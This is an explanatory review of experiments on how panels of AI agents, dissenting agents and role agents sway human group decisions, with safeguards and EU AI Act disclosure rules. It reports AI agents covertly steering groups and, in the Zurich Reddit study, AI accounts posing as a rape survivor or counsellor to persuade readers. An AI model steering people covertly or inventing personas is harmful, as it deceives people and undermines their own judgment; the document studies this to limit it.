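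The human-like advisers did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the advice. People in the income task felt more in control of their decisions with the human-like panel, and people in the dating task found it more useful. But these were the only two significant differences among 30 survey comparisons, and one or two would be expected by chance.

One participant said that the third adviser, William, "felt a bit pushy." In the income task, people who felt more pressure from the human-like panel also switched to its answers more often, so some individuals may be sensitive to a human-like presentation even if the average person isn't. The advisers only stated a prediction and a reason, and an agent that uses people's names and replies to their objections might have a stronger effect than a photograph does. Song and colleagues gave all their agents cartoon faces, so they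 couldn't measure the effect of the faces.

### When agreement counts as evidence

The two studies reach different conclusions about why people follow several agents. Song and colleagues found that ratings of normative influence rose significantly with the number of agents, while ratings of informational influence did not. They conclude that people felt pressure to fit in but didn't take the agents' agreement as a sign that the agents were right. One possible reason is that people see AI agents as parts of one system, so they treat the same view from five of them as repetition.

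Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample. One participant wrote that when the AIs kept disagreeing with them, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." In three of the 12 groups, people who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves switched to its answers more often. This is modest support, because only five of the 24 correlations the researchers checked for intelligence and pressure were significant. The participants' comments are more convincing, though some describe feeling obliged to go along with the majority, which is normative influence.

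The type of question is the most likely explanation for the disagreement. Someone who wants to be right about a person's income has good reason to consider how many others agree, but someone deciding what to think about regulating video games may not. Lee and Lee gave each participant one question of fact and one of values. On the factual question, opinions changed earliest and most when three agents all disagreed with the participant. On the values question, the arrangement of the agents made little difference. The clearest results are for the size of the change in either direction, so they include some people who moved away from the agents.

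This may explain why Song and colleagues found an effect on only one topic. Whether video games make young people violent is partly a question of fact, while whether to allow self-driving cars is more a matter of policy. With only two topics, this explanation is a guess. If it is right, people treated the agents' agreement partly as evidence after all.

The advisers also differed in how independent they looked. Tsuchiya and Baba's trees often disagreed, so participants could see that they weren't all repeating one answer. Song and colleagues' agents never disagreed, which gave people little reason to treat them as separate sources.

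Finally, the survey questions may have missed some informational influence. Song and colleagues asked people whether the agents had influenced or persuaded them, but not whether an opinion seemed more likely to be right because several agents shared it. Someone could treat the agents' agreement as weak evidence and still sincerely say that nobody had persuaded them.

Song and colleagues suggest giving agents varied backgrounds, perspectives and communication styles so that people find what they say more informative. If the agents all run on the same model, this variety could make their agreement seem like better evidence than it is.

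### Unanimous panels and mixed roles

These experiments show that agents can influence people by agreeing with one another, even when people know the agents are AI. They provide much less evidence about six agents with different roles. Song and colleagues chose unanimous agents as the simplest case, whereas a black-hat agent and a yellow-hat agent will usually take opposing positions.

The participants also faced the agents alone, and neither study tested a group of people who had to reach a decision together. A trustee who disagrees with three agents may have four colleagues who also disagree with them, and Asch's results suggest that even one ally makes it much easier to hold out. But if the other trustees have already gone along with the agents, the last one faces pressure from both people and agents.

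Agents with different roles can still present the same view on a narrower point. Suppose the risk agent warns that the library will run out of volunteers, the ideas agent suggests three ways to recruit more, and the process agent lists volunteers as the next item. None of them has taken a side on Sunday opening, but all three have treated volunteers as the main problem. A trustee who thinks the main problem is money may feel outnumbered, and an experiment that measured only support for the trial wouldn't detect this.

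A unanimous panel also can't show what happens when an agent changes its mind. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested this with 480 people in Japan in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. One agent tried to persuade each person to eat more healthily. In three of the four conditions, a second agent listened alongside the person and raised doubts. In two of these, the second agent was persuaded at the third of five turns, and in the other it never was.

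After a friendly chat with the listener, people's attitudes changed 0.63 points more on a five-point scale if the listener gave in than if it held out. When the listener gave in without the friendly chat, attitudes changed 0.43 points less than when it gave in after one. A few minutes of small talk may therefore increase an agent's influence more than a name and a face do, although this experiment and Tsuchiya and Baba's used very different tasks.

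The listener who held out also reduced attitude change by 0.36 points compared with having no listener. But a listener who gave in wasn't significantly more effective than the persuader alone, even after the friendly chat. So the clearest effect of adding a second agent was that people resisted more when that agent stayed unconvinced. People also became more receptive at the turn when the listener gave in, though they rated this afterwards, while rereading the conversation.

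In Lee and Lee's experiment, people who watched the supporters change sides one by one ended up more confident in their opinions than people who faced a single opponent throughout. Some apparently took the growing agreement as accumulating evidence, but others became suspicious because the agents hadn't explained why they changed sides.

A risk agent that drops its objection could affect trustees in the same way. If it does so because a trustee has shown that the insurance covers volunteers who work alone, the change is useful information. But an agent that also aims for consensus, as PTFA's black hat does, might drop an objection just to help the group agree. The trustees can't tell these cases apart unless the agent says what changed its assessment.

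## Agents assigned to disagree

When one AI adviser on a panel dissented, people were more likely to keep their own answer. A designer could try to provide the same protection by adding a dissenting agent, a role agent that argues against whatever most of the group favours. Unlike a black-hat agent, which can look for flaws in any plan, a dissenting agent has no position until the group has one, and it has to change sides if the group does.

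Like a human devil's advocate, an agent assigned to disagree is meant to make it easier for people to voice real doubts. But an agent that never agrees with the majority can also put pressure on people.

### Finding the majority view and opposing it

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, built a dissenting agent on GPT-4o for groups of four. It posts after every eight messages, so that each person has time to give an opinion and respond to someone else's. Each post takes three steps:

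1. The model summarises the group's consensus in three or four sentences, including the evidence people gave for it.
2. Using this summary, the model writes a message that starts by agreeing with something people have said, then gently questions the consensus.
3. Software compares the meaning of the new message with that of the agent's earlier ones, to catch repetition.

An earlier manuscript of the study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, includes the prompts. They define a consensus as a position shared by at least two of the four participants. If the group splits two against two, both positions qualify, and the model has to pick one to challenge.

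Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, used the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The interactive version of their agent checked whether each message analysed the case and supported the position the agent was there to oppose. If the message did both, the agent challenged the person's reasoning in a sentence or two. Otherwise it stayed silent.

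This agent therefore questioned only one side. Someone who argued for the position it opposed might have to defend that position several times, while someone with an equally weak argument against it got no questions. The agent also sometimes repeated itself, and some participants, including one who wrote "Let the devil dance by its own," decided to ignore it.

### Challenging an AI or challenging the group

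Chiang and colleagues tested their agent with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, people made their own predictions, saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case and then voted.

The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult crimes. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

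The control groups had no agent. In the others, the agent opposed either RiskComp or the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout. Only the agent that opposed RiskComp and replied throughout significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). This is roughly seven percentage points at most, or about half a decision out of eight. The study compared four versions with the control, so this result could well be luck. Most of the gain came from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had trained on, not from those it assessed least accurately.

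Agents that opposed the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the agents' arguments weren't convincing enough, or that being challenged made people less confident and less willing to talk. It may also be easier to admit that a program is wrong than to admit your own mistake. But only 17 groups had the interactive version of this agent, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

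An agent with a fixed stance also often argues for the wrong answer. RiskComp was right in about 56% of the cases on average, so an agent that always opposed it was wrong more often than not. The agent could still help if people examined its arguments and rejected the bad ones, but it couldn't identify the bad ones for them.

The most accurate groups were also the least happy with their teamwork. They rated the usefulness of information from other team members at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups with no agent, though some people may have counted the agent as a team member and rated it too. Chiang and colleagues think constant argument caused some discomfort. A designer who chose between the agents using these ratings would probably have rejected the one that seemed to improve accuracy.

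### One junior and three seniors

A dissenting agent might matter more where disagreeing is risky. Lee and colleagues put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", chosen at random. Each group had two 20-minute chats, one to choose an employee to promote and one to choose a contractor. The instructions nudged seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a bold one. Juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluations, although everyone received the same amount.

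Every group had one chat without an agent and one with an agent. In 12 groups, the agent wrote its own counterarguments. In the other 12, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about the private channel. Because the agent mixed the junior's points with its own, the seniors couldn't tell from a post that someone in the group disagreed.

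The table shows how juniors' answers changed compared with chats without an agent. All but the last row use a seven-point scale, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Juniors' answers and messages | Agent wrote its own counterarguments | Agent also rephrased the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | −0.01 | −1.40* |
| Felt marginalised | −0.53* | +0.96* |
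| Satisfied with the process | +0.89* | −1.08* |
| Satisfied with the decision | +1.17* | −0.63* |
| Felt they had influenced the outcome | +0.43 | −1.24* |
| Characters typed | −28 | +130* |

With the counterargument agent, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied. One said it helped that somebody else was disagreeing too. But they didn't feel more comfortable expressing opinions or write more than before. Across the whole experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The agent may mainly have made juniors feel better about decisions that went against them.

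With the private channel, juniors wrote more, though the increase did not hold under a stricter test. They felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied than with no agent. The seniors' ratings hardly changed in either set-up.

These results come from 12 juniors per design. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the counterargument agent alone. That experiment appears to cover the same 12 groups, since the juniors' average comfort rating and its spread are identical, so it doesn't count as a second test.

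The earlier paper helps show how noisy the ratings are. In chats without an agent, its 12 juniors gave an average comfort rating of 3.67. The average for all 24 juniors was 4.25, so the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83, more than a point higher in the same situation. The private channel probably did make things worse, since nearly all the ratings point the same way, but the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

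### Why the private channel backfired

Seniors often dismissed the agent's posts. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one told Lee and colleagues. This did the junior no harm if the agent had written the argument itself, but if the argument was the junior's, they had to watch the seniors dismiss it without knowing it came from a colleague. One junior had expected the agent to give their opinion more weight and felt intimidated when it didn't.

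Rephrasing could also weaken the point. In an example from *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, the junior writes that the leading candidate may suit a government-run company better than a private one. The agent turns this objection into a general remark that experienced candidates may fit public enterprises, but that it depends on the company and the role. The prompt for the promotion task encourages this, because it tells the model to agree with the others first, even when passing on a disagreement.

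Juniors also had to follow the chat, write to the agent and wait for its next turn. They reported more time pressure with the private channel, so some of their discomfort may have come from the extra work rather than from losing credit for their ideas, though the experiment can't separate the two.

The channel also hid from the seniors that a colleague held an objection, which they might have taken more seriously had they known. Lee and colleagues warn that members of a majority could exploit such a channel too. For instance, the chair of the library's trustees could send an opinion to the agent and then agree with its post, making one person's view look like two.

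They still see a possible use for private messages in organisations that punish open dissent severely. This is plausible, but their juniors risked only part of a small payment, so the experiment can't show whether people facing severe punishment would feel safer.

### Whether unbelieved dissent helps

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) argues for making an AI agent the devil's advocate. People often argue poorly for views they don't hold, and constant opposition can strain their relationships with colleagues. An agent avoids both of these problems for the speaker, but listeners can still discount an argument because they know it was assigned.

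*How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment on how a dissenter's perceived sincerity affects human listeners. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that they thought came from other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant on a low amount. In some versions, a third argued for a high amount, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The third person's arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference in participants' thinking came from what they believed about the speaker.

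*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their initial view. In the paper's own experiment, someone who sincerely disagreed did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate tested, as measured by the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. The group knew that one kind of devil's advocate believed the assigned view and that another didn't, but not what the third believed.

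Even people who really held the view they were assigned to argue did worse than people who had simply spoken up, so the assignment itself seems to be part of the problem. Everyone in a chat with a labelled devil's advocate knows about the assignment. This weakens the defence that a dissenting agent can't be accused of insincerity because a language model arguably has no private opinion that contradicts its role.

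Chiang and colleagues suggest that a model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their agent argued against whatever position the majority held. Some of the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study noticed that their agent's stance shifted with the consensus and found it less credible as a result.

The best reply is that an agent may only need to break the group's unanimity. In Asch's experiments, even a dissenter who gave a wrong answer made people less likely to conform. Nemeth, who is sceptical of devil's advocates, makes the same point about dissenters in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. There is some support for this in the finding that the juniors with the counterargument agent felt less marginalised, even though they knew it was an AI. But they felt no more comfortable speaking, and Asch's participants had thought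 the dissenters were sincere.

Assigned dissent can also be useful among people. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, which sets two opposing plans against each other, but they based their plans on better assumptions. Sincere dissent may be even better, but people who already agree can't produce it on demand.

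None of the experiments with dissenting agents compared the agent with a person who sincerely disagreed. Lee and colleagues considered adding a second junior as a comparison but decided against it because it would have changed the three-against-one balance they wanted to study. It is therefore unclear how much of a human ally's effect an agent can reproduce.

### Who decides which view is neglected

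When a group has only two options, as in the predictions about reoffending, opposing the majority means supporting the other option. With three or more, someone has to choose which alternative to defend. Córdova and colleagues left this choice to the model, prompting the devil's advocate to name the group's current favourite for the job, select a rival candidate and give strong reasons for that rival.

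The same prompt forbids the agent from claiming that some attributes matter more than others. This rule is hard to obey, because a reason can't be strong unless the attribute it cites matters. The agent also doesn't help a member who prefers a third candidate, and that member may now have to argue against two well-defended candidates.

Suppose three of the library's trustees favour the Sunday trial, one opposes it because of the strain on volunteers, and one would rather open late on Thursdays. An agent that argues against the trial by warning about volunteers gives the opponent an ally but leaves the trustee who prefers Thursdays alone. It supports one minority view and not the other, although nobody at the meeting asked it to.

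A model that reads only the chat also can't find a view that nobody has typed, and people who feel pressure are the most likely to keep quiet. Because the rule counts two people out of four as a consensus, two fast typists could be treated as the majority while the other two are still reading. Of the designs above, only the private channel let the person with the neglected view choose what the agent would argue, and it left that person feeling worse.

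Some views are also neglected for good reason. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) warns that amplifying minority opinions without proper validation may introduce new biases. If four trustees have read the insurance policy and the fifth has misremembered it, an agent that keeps defending the fifth trustee's version wastes the meeting's time and could talk the others out of a correct belief. The trustees can settle that dispute by checking the policy, but no document can show whether they have given late opening on Thursdays a fair hearing. An agent that speaks up for late opening therefore relies on the judgment of the model or of whoever wrote its prompt.

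## Ways to limit steering

Adding a dissenting agent can protect people from pressure, but that agent can also steer them. Other safeguards give people control over the agents, limit what the agents post, test a set-up for bias, or tell people more about who is speaking. The evidence for most of these safeguards is indirect.

### Control over an agent's presence

If an agent talks too much or makes people feel outnumbered, the group could send it away. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much this kind of control helps. They had 18 pairs of people hold video calls with a voice agent that could speak unprompted and subtly persuade them. Each pair tried three arrangements. In the first, the agent sat at a virtual table with them and could speak at any time. In the second, it sat at the edge and people had to invite it in. In the third, it was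 absent from the call, and people had to go to a private room to talk to it.

When the agent was in the shared space, pairs cooperated more and judged its contributions more critically. But they also felt socially obliged to engage with it, which gave it more chances to influence them. One person felt bad about ignoring it. The agent's presence in the discussion could also affect how people used their control to disengage. A dismiss button may therefore limit steering less than a designer hopes, because people may keep an agent in the conversation out of politeness.

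When people talked to the agent in a private room, each person decided which of its ideas to share with the other. But they also competed more, using the agent to support their own side, and they didn't notice its persuasion because it seemed to confirm what they already thought. So moving an agent out of the shared chat may make it less dominant but also make it harder to see when it redirects people.

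The arrangement in which the agent was most present also gave people the least control over it, so the study can't fully separate the effects of presence and control. The study also used one agent with two people, and a larger group would have to decide who can dismiss the agent. If any of the library's five trustees can remove the risk agent, the trustee who most wants Sunday opening can silence the objections. If removal takes a majority, the trustees who already agree can remove the only agent that supports the fifth trustee's view.

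### One person in charge of several agents

MultiColleagues, the brainstorming system in *Towards AI as Colleagues*, gives one person much more control. The user picks the agents, and the system pauses after every AI reply so the user can type something, let the agents continue, or call a facilitator agent. The facilitator sums up the conversation and asks whether to keep exploring ideas or start narrowing them down. The researchers added the pauses because they had found that uninterrupted AI talk overloads people and leaves less room for their own ideas.

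The pauses mainly address domination. Twenty people tried both MultiColleagues and a single-agent system, and rated their results as better and more novel with MultiColleagues. Those ratings don't show that the agents steered them less, because people can like an idea that came entirely from the agents. Similarly, people can feel that a facilitator has included them without getting a larger share of the talk. The two systems also differed in the number of agents and in other ways, so the comparison can't show what the pauses contributed.

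This control is hard to transfer to a group. If one trustee controls the "continue" button, that trustee becomes a chair with unusual power over which arguments the others hear. If all five have to agree before an agent speaks again, they will spend much of their half hour deciding whether to press the button.

### Limits on how much agents say

The simplest way to keep agents from dominating a discussion is to cap their output. The cap should count words as well as turns, since an agent can take few turns and still write most of the words. It should also apply to all the agents combined, because with a separate cap for each agent, a designer could increase the agents' share of the discussion by adding more of them.

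In the six-hat trial, people wrote about 410 words per chat. If the agents could supply at most 20% of all the words, the six of them would have shared about 100 words, enough for seven posts of their usual length. Roughly one post per hat seems about right for three people choosing a film. The software also has to divide the allowance among the agents. If it goes to whichever agent posts first, the black hat could use most of it on drawbacks before anyone needs a fact from the white hat. A silence output helps here only if the model returns it.

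Some evidence suggests that people want limits. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier group-chat agent, Koala, that people found helpful but disliked when it dominated the discussion. How active people wanted it to be varied by person and task. Liu and colleagues' facilitator posted less after it learned new rules, but the rules also changed what it said. *Ethics Training Agents* used a cap but had no uncapped groups for comparison. None of these results isolates the effect of a cap.

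A cap also does little to prevent redirection. The six-hat agents broke up an agreement with only a few late suggestions, and almost any cap would allow a short post just before a vote.

### Agents that know when to stop adding ideas

Limiting late redirection requires a different rule, under which what agents may do depends on the phase of the discussion. In the six-hat trial, this was the only thing the three fixed messages clearly did better than the agents.

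In the "Explore" phase of MultiColleagues, the agents offer ideas with little regard for constraints, and in the "Focus" phase, they evaluate and filter existing ideas. The facilitator agent monitors the conversation for a good moment to change phase and then asks the user, who decides. The timing of that question still depends on a model, but the user can call the facilitator if it misses the moment.

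A group could use a stricter version. The process agent asks the trustees whether they have finished collecting options, and once they say yes, the software stops calling on the ideas agent unless a trustee asks for it. The ideas agent then can't reopen the decision on its own. The risk agent needs an exception so that it can still raise facts that would make the plan unworkable, such as a gap in the insurance.

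The evidence for such rules is indirect. *Ethics Training Agents* used a coded schedule, and Liu and colleagues' facilitator had rules against re-checking agreements, but neither study measured whether this made groups less likely to change their decision because of a late post. Phases can also steer a group. If the process agent asks after five minutes whether the trustees are ready to decide, the option with the most early support has an advantage.

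### Swapping parts of the set-up

A designer can look for steering by changing one part of a set-up and comparing what groups decide. For example, the designer could have the risk agent speak at every pause and the ideas agent every five minutes, instead of the other way round. Other options are to reverse the order in which the software calls on the agents or to run the same prompts on another company's model. If every group starts with the same sheet of risks and benefits, a consistent difference in votes between set-ups is steering.

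Researchers have used parts of this method. Parisi and colleagues compared prompts, and Choi and colleagues swapped the sides and models of their simulated debaters. Neither study tested several role agents in a discussion among people, the case that designers of role agents most need to understand.

The main obstacle to testing for steering is the number of groups required. Suppose 45% of boards approve Sunday opening under one version and 60% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% threshold, a designer needs about 173 boards for each version, or 1,730 trustees across both. A test with ten boards per version would probably miss a gap of that size. Asking trustees to rate their support on a scale before and after the discussion would take fewer groups, but still far more than one library has.

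Part of the test doesn't need any people. The designer can write two transcripts that differ only in which option is the status quo. In one, the library is closed on Sundays and the trustees are considering opening. In the other, it is open and they are considering closing. If the risk agent mostly finds risks in opening in the first transcript and in closing in the second, it favours the status quo. The designer can run this a few hundred times in an afternoon. This part of the test shows only what the agent posts, not how trustees respond. Simulated trustees are a poor substitute for real ones because models often change their answers for no outside reason.

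Swaps also miss any bias that all the versions share. If every model treats volunteers as the main issue, the votes may come out the same each time, and the designer may wrongly conclude that the agents had no effect.

### Rules from the model's developer

The company that trains a model can also set limits on steering. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It organised the version issued on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version already told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

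In its new text on good intentions, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may bring up consequences a person has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. This is a good standard for a process agent that might otherwise announce what the group "really" agrees on.

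OpenAI's guidelines do less to restrain agents that are assigned a stance. Models should approach questions objectively by default, but users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, as a role prompt does. Developers can direct the model within limits set by OpenAI, and users can direct it within the limits set by both. So if a trustee tells an agent assigned to raise risks to stop, the developer's prompt could still take priority.

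Any rule about serving people's intentions is also hard to apply to a group whose members want different things. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of OpenAI's aims than of how a GPT agent will behave in a meeting.

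### Telling people who is speaking

None of these safeguards involves telling people that a speaker is an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted undisclosed AI-written comments for several months on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts appeared to belong to people, and in some comments the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers argued that a realistic test of persuasion required people not to know they were reading AI-written comments, but they decided not to publish the results after widespread criticism.

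The personas offered invented experience as evidence, so someone who changed their mind after reading a survivor's account had relied on events that never happened. A label would have told readers that the writer had no such past. But the experiment didn't test labelled comments, so it can't show how much less persuasive they would have been. It also took place in a public forum, where nobody had to reach a joint decision.

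Labels seem to do less to limit steering once people know they are talking to AI. Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment knew this and still felt more pressure from five agents than from one. A label can also make people ignore good arguments, as when some Korean seniors dismissed a junior's objection because an AI had posted it. The best reason to label agents is that people shouldn't be deceived about who they are talking to, even if the label doesn't change how anyone votes.

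People also need to know when several agents share one model and one operator. A notice for the trustees might read, "All three agents run on the same model, and one designer wrote their instructions." The notice is meant to counter pressure, particularly the mistake of treating three agents as three independent opinions. Neither Song and colleagues nor Tsuchiya and Baba compared people who got such a notice with people who didn't, so their experiments don't show whether it works. Related evidence from *The Illusion of Consensus* is discouraging, because people made a similar mistake even when they knew better. A notice at the top of the chat may well have the same problem, since people would have to remember it when the agents agree.

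Posting everything under one name might work better, since Song and colleagues found that a single agent put less pressure on people than several agents making the same arguments. The library could use one "library assistant" that marks each post as a risk, an idea or a note about process. Trustees would still see which role a point came from, but not three separate speakers. However, Song and colleagues' agents all took the same side, so it is a guess that this would help with mixed roles.

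A designer could also publish the role prompts. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted with an AI companion for a month without knowing its goal for each conversation. The researchers then revealed those goals and the companion's strategies, which left some people feeling empowered and others disenchanted. They recommend letting people see this information on demand. The chats were private and the reveal came afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether knowing an agent's goals in advance makes people in a group harder to steer.

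### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act now covers part of this. The rules most relevant to role agents took effect at different times.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, for systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
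| The same marks, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |

The dates for disclosure and marking come from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty to disclose went ahead and that national authorities can enforce it.

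That duty falls on providers, the companies or people who develop and supply a system. They must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Covington's summary of Article 50(5), the information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. An agent called "Risk agent (AI)" would probably meet this standard, but one called Cody with no label probably wouldn't. The machine-readable marks are for software to detect, so they wouldn't help a trustee reading the chat.

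The Zurich experiment ended more than a year before the duty applied. Researchers running a similar one today might invoke the Act's exception for scientific research, but according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, which describes the draft guidelines, the duties still apply if researchers put a system into service or use its outputs outside the research context. Posting comments on a public forum could well count as such use, though that is an interpretation, not a ruling.

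The ban on manipulation is much narrower than the definition of steering. According to DLA Piper (2025), it applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban explicitly covers groups as well as individuals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the techniques must also be significantly harmful. Agents that deceived an investment club into losing its members' savings might fall under the ban. A designer who secretly timed the ideas agent so that the trustees ran out of time to discuss Sunday opening would be manipulating them, but keeping a library closed one day a week is unlikely to count as significant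 harm.

The duty to disclose doesn't require a provider to tell people that several agents share a model or an operator. Six such agents could each be correctly labeled as AI, agree with one another throughout a meeting, and lead the group to think that six separate systems had reached the same conclusion.
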